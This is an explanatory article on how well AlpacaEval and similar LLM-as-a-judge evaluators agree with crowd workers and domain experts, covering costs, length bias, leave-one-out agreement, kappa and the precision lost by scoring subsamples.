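# How well AlpacaEval and similar automatic evaluators agree with human annotators, and what is lost by scoring only part of the test set

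## What AlpacaEval measures and what it costs

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of how well a language model answers ordinary written requests. The tested model answers 805 requests, and another language model, the judge, compares each answer with a fixed reference model's answer to the same request. The score, or win rate, is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. Researchers at Stanford University released the tool in May 2023 as a cheap substitute for paying people to compare answers, and by March 2024 its public leaderboard ranked more than 120 models.

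A developer who relies on an AlpacaEval score assumes that people reading the same answers would mostly agree with the automatic judge. The developer also assumes that the 805 requests, or only 100 or 200 of them when time is short, are enough to separate the models that matter.

### Requests without an answer key

AlpacaEval tests instruction following. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), the research project from which AlpacaEval grew, describes a task in which a user writes an instruction and a model writes a response. The response is good or bad by a human standard that nobody can observe directly. Researchers can observe choices, so they show a person two responses to the same instruction and ask which is better.

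AlpacaEval compares two answers because its open-ended prompts have no answer key like the one a short script can use to mark a multiple-choice exam. One prompt asks what toys a parent could buy for imaginative play, which has thousands of good replies, few of which share any wording. Older automatic metrics scored a text by its similarity to known good answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) points out that these metrics do badly on such prompts because nobody can collect enough good answers to cover the valid ones. Comparing the tested model's answer with a reference model's answer avoids this problem. However, the reference answer may be mediocre or wrong, and the tested model still gets credit for beating it.

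### One prompt, step by step

Take the question about toys. The tested model writes its answer. The reference model's answer already exists, since the makers ship a stored set with the software. The software then puts the two answers in random order, because judges tend to favour whichever comes first, and sends them to the judge together with the request. The judge picks one. The software undoes the shuffle and records a preference *p* for the tested model: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and one half where the two answers are identical. After the last prompt it takes the average:

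win rate = 100 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₈₀₅) / 805

A model that wins 322 of the 805 comparisons scores 40%, and the reference model, compared with itself, scores 50% by construction. The software derives the random order from the text of the instruction, so a given instruction gets the same order each time the test is rerun. The tool's README documents all this on the *AlpacaEval* page of PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software.

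AlpacaEval has two versions. In version 1, GPT-4 compared the tested model's answers with those of a reference model, text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. It ranked the two answers to each prompt, so the tested model either won or lost. Version 2, which became the default in January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) as both the reference and the judge. The judge outputs a single token (a word or word fragment), and the software calculates the score from the probabilities the judge assigned to the two possible choices. If the judge gave the tested model's answer a probability of 0.8, the prompt adds 0.8 to the sum. Since March 2024 the headline figure has been a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the score would be if both models' answers were equally long.

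A win rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which version of AlpacaEval produced it. Alpaca 7B, a small model from the same Stanford group, won 26.5% of its comparisons under version 1 and 2.6% under version 2. The model was the same, but version 2 used a much stronger opponent and a different judge.

The 805 prompts come from five public collections:

| Source | Prompts |
|---|---|
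| Self-instruct test set | 252 |
| Open Assistant test set | 188 |
| Koala test set | 156 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness test set | 129 |
| Vicuna test set | 80 |

AlpacaEval's prompts range from "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression" to a request for free code-scanning tools. Dubois and colleagues chose the mix to resemble what visitors had typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca, whose logs they could not release for privacy reasons. To check the resemblance, they took 200 real requests from those logs and scored eleven systems on both sets. The two sets of win rates matched closely (*r*² = 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit), which is decent evidence that the public prompts could substitute for the private ones in 2023. Because the same automatic judges scored both sets, the match doesn't show whether those judges were accurate. The real requests were also short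 and simple, and were put to a weak model.

AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval share these prompts, and readers easily mix up their results, but the developers warn that the scores are not comparable. AlpacaFarm used a pool of 13 simulated annotators, meant to reproduce how people disagree with one another, and cut answers off at 300 tokens. AlpacaEval uses one consistent judge and allows 2,000 tokens.

### Agreement, ranking and precision

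People who ask whether AlpacaEval "works" may have quite different questions in mind.

Item-level agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the judge picks the same answer as a person. It matters most to someone who will use the individual verdicts, for example as training data.

Others care only about the order of the models. Ranking agreement measures how closely the order by automatic score matches the order by human preference, usually as a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the two orders are identical. The human order often comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. A judge can do well on item-level agreement and poorly on ranking agreement, or the reverse. A judge whose errors are frequent but random will still rank the models correctly, because the errors largely cancel over hundreds of prompts. One that consistently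 favors long answers may get more individual pairs right and yet rank every long-winded model too high. This is a systematic error, which pushes scores in one direction and does not shrink with more prompts.

The precision of a win rate has more to do with the prompts than the judge, since another 805 requests of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different result. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error, and it is larger when only a subsample (part of the test prompts) is scored. On the version 1 leaderboard, Guanaco-65B had a win rate of 71.8% and Vicuna-13B had 70.4%, each with a standard error of 1.6 points on the full 805 prompts, so this evidence is too weak to call the first model better. A small standard error doesn't show that people agree with the judge, because a precise win rate can still reflect the judge's quirks.

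### The price of a run

The case for automatic judging rested largely on the expense of human judging. Dubois and colleagues paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a median of $21 an hour. Having them assess one model on the 805 prompts cost $242, or about $300 per 1,000 comparisons, with only one person judging each pair of answers. AlpacaEval's developers estimate that 1,000 comparisons take 36,800 seconds, so assessing a single model takes more than eight hours of human labour.

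The version 1 judge cost $13.60 per 1,000 comparisons, or $11 for a full run. The makers advertise that a version 2 run costs less than $10 and takes less than three minutes. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, gave a similar figure of $10 per model for AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with $25 for its own automatic benchmark, Arena-Hard. It listed the cost of Chatbot Arena's human votes only as "Very High".

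With a more recent judge, a single pass over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would cost about $8. The best evidence comes from *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models as judges on three benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, and repeated every comparison ten times. The experiment cost on the order of $5,000, and its design implies roughly half a million judgements, or about one cent each. Two pilot studies cost $33 for some 3,700 judgements, which is nearly the same rate. These figures are averages over judges with different prices, and the judges had to write an explanation before each verdict, which version 2 of AlpacaEval does not require.

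A judge that writes less costs less to run. In November 2026, Roboflow, a software company that publishes model prices, listed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo's stored answers average about 2,000 characters, so two answers of that length make around 1,000 tokens at the usual four characters per token. With 300 more for the request and the judge's directions, 805 comparisons take about a million input tokens, which cost a little over $2. A one-token verdict adds almost nothing, while 300 tokens of explanation per verdict would roughly double the bill. The price of judging a full run has therefore stayed somewhere between $2 and $11 since 2023, depending on the judge's token prices and how much it writes.

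These figures exclude the cost of generating the answers. The tested model has to answer every prompt, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. If GPT-4.1 were the tested model, 805 answers of 2,000 characters would cost a little over $3, more than having the same model judge them with terse output. Some methods generate many more answers. One system in the AlpacaFarm study generated 1,024 candidates for each instruction and kept the one that a scoring model scored highest. Over the full set, that means more than 800,000 answers, which would cost far more to generate than the 805 comparisons would cost to judge.

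Using a subsample lowers the cost of both generating and judging answers, provided the developer chooses it before generating them. The software has a setting that caps the number of prompts it generates answers for and evaluates. With 200 prompts instead of 805, the cost of the GPT-4.1 example falls from about $5.40 to about $1.35, and the cost of a round of crowd work falls from $242 to $60. If the answers already exist, only the judging gets cheaper. This was the case for Ayyagari, who generated each answer once and stored it before the ten rounds of judging.

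Scoring a subsample therefore saves about four dollars for one ordinary model, which is hardly worth any loss of precision. Subsampling makes more sense for a team that tests hundreds of intermediate versions of a model during training, or whose model's answers are expensive to produce, and it makes even more sense when people do the judging.

### Intended use, and the state of the tool in 2026

AlpacaEval's developers recommend it for model development, where a team needs many quick evaluations on simple instructions. They advise against using it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model. In the README on PyPI, they explain that the prompts may not resemble advanced use, that automatic judges can reward style over factual accuracy, and that the test does not assess the harm a model might do. They also say on the leaderboard's site, Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*,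 that the benchmark is neither comprehensive nor a gold standard.

The AlpacaEval maintainers also acknowledge limits in their own checks. They validated the judge against labels from 16 crowd workers, who themselves seemed to favour long answers and lists over correct ones. Comparing a judge with human labels also cannot show whether a win rate against one fixed reference model is a sensible way to evaluate models. Outsiders submitted many of the leaderboard's entries, and the maintainers committed to rerunning only models that reached the top five.

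As of late 2026, the AlpacaEval leaderboard is out of date. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, gives the last update as December 27, 2024, so the leaderboard includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. The code received some later changes, including an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge in August 2025. On August 2, 2026, OpenTrain, a site that checks whether research code is still usable, found that the last change was 358 days old.

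A more serious obstacle is that the official judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, is no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists its shutdown date as March 26, 2026. The stored reference answers are still available, so anyone can run the comparison with a substitute judge, but the result does not belong on the old leaderboard.

Researchers still use the benchmark. Ayyagari reran all 805 prompts in 2026 and reported win rates without the length correction. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026), a statistics paper, uses the prompts and the fixed GPT-4 answers to test twelve newer models. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), on steering models away from unsafe output, reports an AlpacaEval win rate with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the paper's own judging instructions and half a point for each tie. That win rate has little in common with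 a version 2 score from 2024 beyond the name and the prompts. Human-agreement figures for the GPT-4 judges may not apply to GPT-4.1 mini, and there is little time to measure its agreement separately because OpenAI plans to shut the model down on January 14, 2027.

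## Agreement with crowd workers on the same pairs of answers

AlpacaEval's figures for agreement on individual pairs of answers come from labels that the AlpacaFarm team bought on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2023. The version 1 judge matched the majority of the workers on 69.2% of pairs, while a single worker matched the majority on 65.7%. At face value, the judge is better at the task than a single worker, even though it disagrees with the majority on nearly a third of pairs. Interpreting these figures requires knowing who the workers were and how the team calculated the percentages.

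### The workers and their task

Dubois and colleagues tested 34 workers on 25 pairs of answers that five student authors had already labelled, using only pairs on which most of the five agreed. They kept the 16 workers who matched the authors' choices more than 70% of the time. During the labelling, they also compared each worker's choices with GPT-4's and deleted the labels of one worker who agreed with the model only about half the time.

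Both filters raise the measured agreement. The qualifying test screened out people whose taste differed from the authors', so the remaining workers probably agree with one another more than 16 arbitrary people would. The second check used GPT-4 to screen workers whose labels were later used to evaluate GPT-4. Dropping the worker with 50% agreement was sensible, since random clicking would produce the same rate, and one person's labels can't have moved the result far.

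For each pair, workers picked one answer and marked it as either "better" or "slightly better". They could not declare a tie. The guidelines asked them to consider whether an answer was helpful, natural and accurate, but ultimately to go by their own preference. About 18% of the choices were "slightly better", some of them on pairs that differed only in punctuation. The team's experiments counted all the "slightly better" choices as full votes.

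Most pairs have a label from only one worker. To measure agreement, the team drew about 650 pairs, spread across 22 models and the prompt collections, and had four workers label each. The answers date from AlpacaFarm, so they are short, and most come from small 2023 models. The agreement figures therefore come from an easier reading task than comparing two long answers from current models.

### Leave-one-out agreement

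Suppose three of the four workers prefer answer A and one prefers B. The calculation compares each worker's label with the majority label of the other three. The three workers who chose A each match, because the remaining labels are two As and a B. The worker who chose B doesn't match, because the other three all chose A. The workers' average score on this pair is therefore 75%.

The same calculation scores the judge by comparing its verdict with each of the four majorities. Here all four are A, so the judge scores 100% if it picked A and 0% if it picked B. The published figures are the averages of these scores over all the pairs.

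| Split among the four workers | Average worker's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 100% | 100% or 0% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 100% or 0% |
| 2 to 2 | 0% | 50% |

If everyone chose at random, the workers and the judge would both average 50%, although the last row seems to disadvantage the workers. When the four workers split evenly, removing any one label leaves a majority for the other answer, so every worker is scored as wrong, while the judge scores 50% whichever answer it picks. Unanimous pairs offset this, because every worker is scored as right and the judge can still be wrong.

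Comparing both the automatic evaluator and individual annotators with the majority vote of three people avoids the common mistake of holding them to different standards. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of persuasive arguments, the judge agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. Part of that gap exists because a majority is steadier than one person's opinion and therefore easier to match.

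### The judge, the workers and the longer answer

The documentation on PyPI lists these results for the AlpacaFarm labels, all in percent:

| Who or what chooses | Agreement with the majority | "Bias" | "Variance" | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1 judge) | 69.2 | 28.4 | 14.6 | 68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.1 | 30.2 | 15.6 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5 | 32.3 | 8.2 | 79 |
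| One worker | 65.7 | 0 | 34.3 | 64 |
| Claude (2023) | 65.3 | 32.4 | 18.5 | 66 |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2 | 37.8 | 0 | 100 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 57.3 | 39.4 | 34.1 | 59 |

The last column covers only pairs whose answers differ by more than 30 characters. The earlier AlpacaFarm judges did slightly worse than the version 1 judge. The pool of 13 simulated annotators reached 65% agreement and the best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%, compared with 66% for a held-out crowd worker.

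A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the crowd workers more often than ChatGPT does and comes within 3.5 points of a single worker. Its agreement is 12 points above the 50% expected from coin-flipping, compared with 19 points above for the GPT-4 judge. This does not prove that GPT-4 also judges by length, since longer answers may often be better (and the rule does badly at ranking whole models). It does mean that agreement in the high sixties is weak evidence of careful reading. Llama 3 70B favoured long answers much more strongly than the workers did, yet it agreed with their majority more often than a single worker did.

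The "bias" and "variance" columns do not show the usual statistical quantities. The judge labels each pair four times. "Bias" is the share of pairs on which the judge's most common verdict differs from the workers' most common choice. "Variance" is the leave-one-out measure applied to the judge itself, or how often one of its verdicts differs from the majority of its other three. In statistics, bias is the gap between an average estimate and the truth, variance is the average squared distance from that average, and the squared bias plus the variance gives the expected squared error. AlpacaEval's versions count mismatches with a majority, and they don't sum to the judge's rate of disagreement with the workers. For the GPT-4 judge they sum to 43.0, although it disagrees with the workers only 30.8% of the time, because a verdict that differs from the judge's usual one sometimes matches the workers'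 choice.

Low variance makes a result easier to reproduce, and the developers recommend judges with a variance below 20%. But it is weak evidence of quality, since the rule of always picking the longer answer has a variance of zero. The workers' bias is zero only because the developers define the workers' majority vote as correct.

### What a perfect judge would score

A judge that made no mistakes would still fall well short of 100% on this measure, because the workers make mistakes. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that one answer in every pair is truly better, and that each worker independently picks it 74% of the time. The majority of three workers is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

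0.74³ + 3 × 0.74² × 0.26 = 0.83

A fourth worker agrees with that majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.74 × 0.83 + 0.26 × 0.17 = 0.66

This is almost exactly the 65.7% in the table, because 74% was chosen to match it. A perfect judge would agree with the majority whenever the majority was right, which is about 83% of the time. The GPT-4 judge's 69.2% is a little over halfway from chance to that ceiling. To score 69.2%, the judge would have to pick the truly better answer about 79% of the time. The longer-answer rule would have to pick it about 68% of the time to reach its own score.

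The ceiling also depends on how many workers vote on each pair. With the same workers, a perfect judge would agree with a single worker 74% of the time, with the majority of three 83% of the time, and with the majority of five 89% of the time. Agreement figures from studies with different panel sizes are therefore not comparable, even if the judges and workers are equally good.

On this model, if a second group of four equally good workers labelled the same pairs, its most common choice would differ from the first group's on about 28% of them. The GPT-4 judge's figure in the "bias" column is 28.4%, so four GPT-4 verdicts taken together are roughly as close to the workers' vote as another four workers would be.

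The model's weakest assumption is that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that workers are unanimous on 31% of pairs and equally likely to prefer either answer on the rest. One worker would still agree with the majority about 66% of the time, but the best possible judge would do no better, because the majority on the remaining pairs would be random. The workers' 65.7% is therefore compatible with a maximum possible agreement for a judge of anywhere from 66% to 83%. The judge's score suggests that the maximum is above the very bottom of that range. Votes would be unanimous on about 30% of pairs if all were equally hard, and on 40% in the second case, so counting unanimous votes in the released labels would help show which is closer to the truth.

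Other studies suggest that agreement does vary a good deal from pair to pair. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the same leave-one-out measure on a wider range of tasks. Its workers agreed with the majority about 74% of the time on extracting information and on reasoning over numbers, but only 63% on brainstorming and 60% on open questions. People can reasonably want different things from a brainstorm, and if half want five crisp ideas and half want twenty, a judge has no shared preference to match.

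Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found a similar pattern when 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers classified texts from 14 political science studies. The texts that divided the students also divided the models and the crowd workers, and clarifying a vague set of rules raised agreement among the students and between students and models. AlpacaFarm's instructions end by telling workers to go by their own preference, which is very vague, so some of the workers' disagreement probably comes from the instructions.

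Some of the disagreement arises because people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days and chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. These figures are rough because there were only 75 comparisons, and unlike AlpacaEval's answers, the ones compared were meant to draw on remembered facts about the user. Even so, an automatic judge can hardly be expected to agree with a person much more often than that person repeats their own choices.

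### Whether the judge is better than a person

AlpacaEval's documentation describes the version 1 judge as "better than humans on all the considered metrics", which were price, speed and agreement with the majority. The judge is clearly cheaper and faster. Its lead in agreement was 3.5 points on about 650 pairs, with a standard error of about 1.8 points under the simple model above. The lead is probably real, but a true lead of one point or six would also fit the data. Researchers have since proposed stricter procedures, such as *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a statistical test of whether a model may replace human annotators.

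Even if the judge's lead over individual workers is real, it would not mean that the judge has better taste. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a judge that always picks A matches the majority of three people 78% of the time, while a randomly chosen person, who picks A only 70% of the time, matches it 61% of the time. AlpacaEval prompts the judge to give the ranking that the majority of humans would give, whereas the workers were instructed to state their own preference. The workers might have scored higher if they had been asked to predict the majority's choice.

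A stronger claim would be that the judge picks the truly better answer more often than a worker does. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows when human labels can support such a claim even though nobody observes the truth. Two workers who are both right must agree, so if one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, their rate of agreement is at least the square of their accuracy. The average worker's accuracy is then at most the square root of that rate. Under a further mild assumption, the judge's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the majority of workers. The judge is therefore more accurate than the average worker if its agreement with the majority exceeds the square root of the workers' agreement with each other.

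AlpacaEval's judge does not pass this test. Two people from the same population who choose independently agree at least half the time on average. The threshold is the square root of that agreement rate, so it is at least 70.7%, which is above the judge's 69.2%. With the 62% agreement that the simple model implies, the threshold rises to 78%. Both thresholds are cautious, so failing the test doesn't show that the judge is worse than a worker, only that these labels can't establish that it is better.

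The lead also disappeared when Lyu and colleagues collected new labels. They obtained four labels for each of 1,752 pairs from 16 workers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. For every prompt, they compared a baseline model's answer with two longer answers and two shorter ones, so length did not indicate which model had written which answer.

| Who or what chooses | AlpacaFarm labels | HREF labels |
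|---|---|---|
| One worker | 65.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | 43.1% |

GPT-4 fell from 3.5 points above a worker to 7.6 points below. Llama 3.1 70B, the best judge without a human-written answer in its prompt, scored 66.2%. It scored slightly higher than the workers, at 67.9%, only when the prompt included such an answer. Length is unlikely to explain the whole change, because the tasks were different, the answers came from stronger models, and both workers and judges could declare a tie, which lowers every score a little (random choice scored 48.2%). But without length, it is hard to explain why the rule of picking the longer answer did so much worse. These workers spent about three minutes on each pair, compared with about 37 seconds for AlpacaFarm's workers, and slightly preferred the shorter answer.

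Dubois and colleagues, who developed AlpacaEval, found that the AlpacaFarm workers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the one containing a list 69% of the time. They thought this had more to do with the labelling set-up than with what people really want, and the HREF result supports them. Still, preferring the longer answer is not always a mistake, because it may contain more of what the user needed. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), on a French public voting site for chatbots, notes that an earlier attempt to correct rankings for style could not determine whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality.

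Factual accuracy is a clearer case. In AlpacaFarm, training a small model on crowd workers' preferences raised its human win rate from 44% to 55%, about the same as ChatGPT's when ChatGPT was told to keep its answers short. The training also more than doubled the length of the model's answers. When asked who made Berlin, the model confidently credited the city's expansion to "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", though Bismarck was never mayor. The AlpacaFarm team said it could not tell whether the training had improved the model's knowledge.

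In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowd workers rated 900 texts for overall quality, and another marked specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Workers also missed many errors. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, they found more factual errors than the workers had, and the gap was widest for texts written in an assertive tone. An automatic judge that detected those errors would agree less with the crowd.

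Even a judge that always picks the more accurate answer can often disagree with human annotators. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used pairs of similar long answers, with one to three false names, dates or numbers planted in one answer of each pair. Three annotators compared them. They called 18% of the pairs a tie, and in the rest they picked the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time. A judge that caught every planted error would have disagreed with them on almost a quarter of the pairs where they chose an answer.

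## Agreement with expert annotators

Crowd workers overlook many factual errors, so a judge that agrees with them may overlook them too. A better check is to compare the judge with people who know enough to spot the errors. In studies from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 agreed with such people 60% to 96% of the time. Much of that range comes from which answer pairs the researchers chose and how they handled ties.

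### The 85% figure

The best-known result is from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), where GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better.

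These experts were mostly graduate students, whom the team paid about $35 an hour. They could see reference solutions to some of the mathematics and reasoning questions. They were probably more careful than typical crowd workers, but each person voted on randomly chosen questions and so might well have judged answers outside their own field.

Voters could declare a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and the team counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. The 85% leaves out every comparison in which either side had a tie. These are the results for the first part of each question:

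| | GPT-4 and an expert | Two experts | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 66% of 1,343 | 63% of 721 | 33% |
| Without ties | 85% of 859 | 81% of 479 | 50% |

Dropping the ties removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and an expert. The counts imply that the two agreed on only about a third of those. AlpacaEval's judge has to pick a winner on such pairs. If it matched an expert's forced choice on half of them, its overall agreement would be about 72%. By the same reasoning, two experts would agree about 71% of the time. The 72% estimate is much closer than the headline figure to the 69% agreement between the version 1 judge and crowd workers.

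A judge that always voted with the majority of the experts would have agreed with an individual expert 81% of the time with ties included, and 90% without them. This ceiling is inflated because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Still, GPT-4's 66% agreement with ties included is 15 points below it, a gap that doesn't show when GPT-4's 85% is compared with the experts' 81% without ties.

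Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models were. GPT-4 agreed with the experts about 70% of the time when the models had similar win rates, and close to 100% when one was far better. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training in following instructions, so many of the pairs were easy to judge. Developers usually want to compare models of similar quality, where agreement was lowest.

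The experts were not fully independent of GPT-4 when they voted. When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the website displayed its verdict and explanation and asked whether they were reasonable. The experts called them reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. But someone who has just read GPT-4's reasons may look for the same things in the next pair, and any changed votes that entered the count would have raised the agreement directly.

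### Attractive answers that are wrong

GPT-4 often misjudged answers to mathematics questions. Zheng and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to ten such questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. In one example, a customer buys books worth $280 in total, and the two answers give $115 and $295. GPT-4 wrote out the sum, arrived at $295 and judged that answer correct, although it got $280 when given the question without the answers. The failures fell to 3 in 20 when GPT-4 first solved each problem and was then given its solution as a reference. AlpacaEval's judge gets no such reference, and in version 2 it outputs a single token, so it cannot write out any working.

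Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tested this weakness more systematically. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. For 319 of the pairs, the "adversarial" set, they tried to make the wrong answer look better. Their most common method was to pair a weaker model's answer to the original instruction with a polished answer to a similar but different instruction, usually from a stronger model. They ran eight ChatGPT-based checks on each candidate pair, discarded the pairs that most of the checks got right, and edited the rest by hand.

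The other 100 pairs, the "natural" set, came from existing collections, including AlpacaFarm. The researchers removed or rewrote any pair in which neither answer was objectively better. To measure human agreement, two of the paper's authors who had not built the pairs labelled a sample of 80. They agreed on 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones.

| Who or what chooses | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
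|---|---|---|
| Two experts, agreement with each other | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| AlpacaFarm model trained on crowd workers' choices | 70.0% | 38.0% |

The natural set is relevant to AlpacaEval because it includes some pairs from AlpacaFarm. After the researchers removed pairs with no objectively better answer, GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the remaining pairs correctly. This suggests that much of GPT-4's disagreement with crowd workers arises on pairs where people have no shared standard.

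The adversarial result is less reassuring, though its size depends on how the pairs were built. The ChatGPT filter kept only pairs that a weaker judge had already gotten wrong, and nobody knows how often such pairs occur among AlpacaEval's answers. The weakness may come from crowd workers' choices. The AlpacaFarm team trained a small scoring model on those choices, and it scored the answer that didn't follow the instruction higher in more than half of the adversarial pairs (last row of the table).

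Adding a few explicit rules to the prompt, such as prioritising whether the answer carries out the instruction, raised GPT-4's adversarial score from 73.1% to 80.8%. With the same rules, asking it to reason before choosing lowered the score to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning often favoured the more polished answer.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on the public voting site, reports a similar pattern for ordinary user requests. Two experts relabelled a random sample of battles between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model. When the opponent was Llama 2 13B, the experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time, while the GPT-4 judge agreed with one expert 81.0% of the time and with the other 78.5%. When the opponent was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a stronger model, the experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 76.3% and 79.3% of the time. The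 judge's agreement was clearly lower than the experts' only against Llama 2 13B, where the experts agreed more often. The site's visitors also agreed with the experts less often there than the experts did with each other, which the paper attributes mostly to visitors making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. With 160 battles in the sample, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so the pattern is only suggestive.

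### Dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of subject experts in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They ran AlpacaEval's software on their own prompts, 25 about diet and 25 about mental health, and GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten registered dietitians, with an average of about 10 years in their profession, and ten clinical psychologists, with an average of about 15, compared the same answers for their field. Ten lay people per field later did the same. Everyone had to choose one answer.

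| Whose choices agree | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as a specialist, and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |

The judge agreed much more with lay people than with specialists. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. Telling the judge to act as a specialist slightly increased its agreement with specialists and reduced its agreement with lay people.

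The specialists' written reasons help explain the gap. One dietitian rejected an answer for a misleading claim about carbohydrates. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. The judge often missed such problems, and its explanations tended to repeat details from the answers. It also treated more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the specialists often wanted short answers that would not overwhelm a client.

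The judge probably does agree less with specialists than with lay people, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. All of the judge's agreement percentages are multiples of four, as they would be if each of the 25 prompts in each field counted once. The gap is then four prompts in dietetics and five in mental health. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference, but that seems to treat every person's vote as separate evidence, although the ten people voting on a prompt are all compared with the same verdict. Over 50 prompts, the gap is 18 points with a standard error of about 9.

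### Agreement beyond chance

Part of any agreement is luck, and the amount of luck varies from study to study. Suppose a strong model competes with a weak one on 100 prompts, and an expert and the judge each prefer the strong model's answer 80 times:

| | Judge picks strong model | Judge picks weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert picks strong model | 70 | 10 |
| Expert picks weak model | 10 | 10 |

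The raw agreement is 80%. But if both had ignored the answers and picked the strong model at random 80% of the time, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the prompts. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement goes from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each model had won half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

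In pairwise comparisons, kappa depends on how the analyst groups the choices. The table groups them by model. If the answers appeared in random order and the analyst grouped the same choices by position (first or second answer), each position would win about half the time, and kappa would rise to 0.60. Grouping by model is stricter because it gives no credit for knowing which model is usually better. Readers need to know which method a study used to interpret its kappa.

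This ambiguity doesn't arise when annotators mark one answer at a time. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional tasks, two experts and several LLM judges marked whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks met each criterion in a rubric. The two experts' kappa with each other was 0.59. GPT-4.1's kappa with the experts averaged 0.61, o4-mini's averaged 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5's averaged 0.54.

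This result is encouraging because AlpacaEval added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in 2025, but the rubric made the judging much easier by specifying in advance what mattered in an answer. Checking whether an answer mentions a filing deadline is easier than deciding which of two answers a lawyer would prefer.

### Replacing one member of a panel

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* gives a rule for deciding whether a judge is good enough to use in place of a person, which neither percentage agreement nor kappa can establish. The procedure sets aside one human annotator at a time and checks whether the judge or that annotator better matches the remaining annotators. It requires at least three annotators, and the paper recommends 50 to 100 items.

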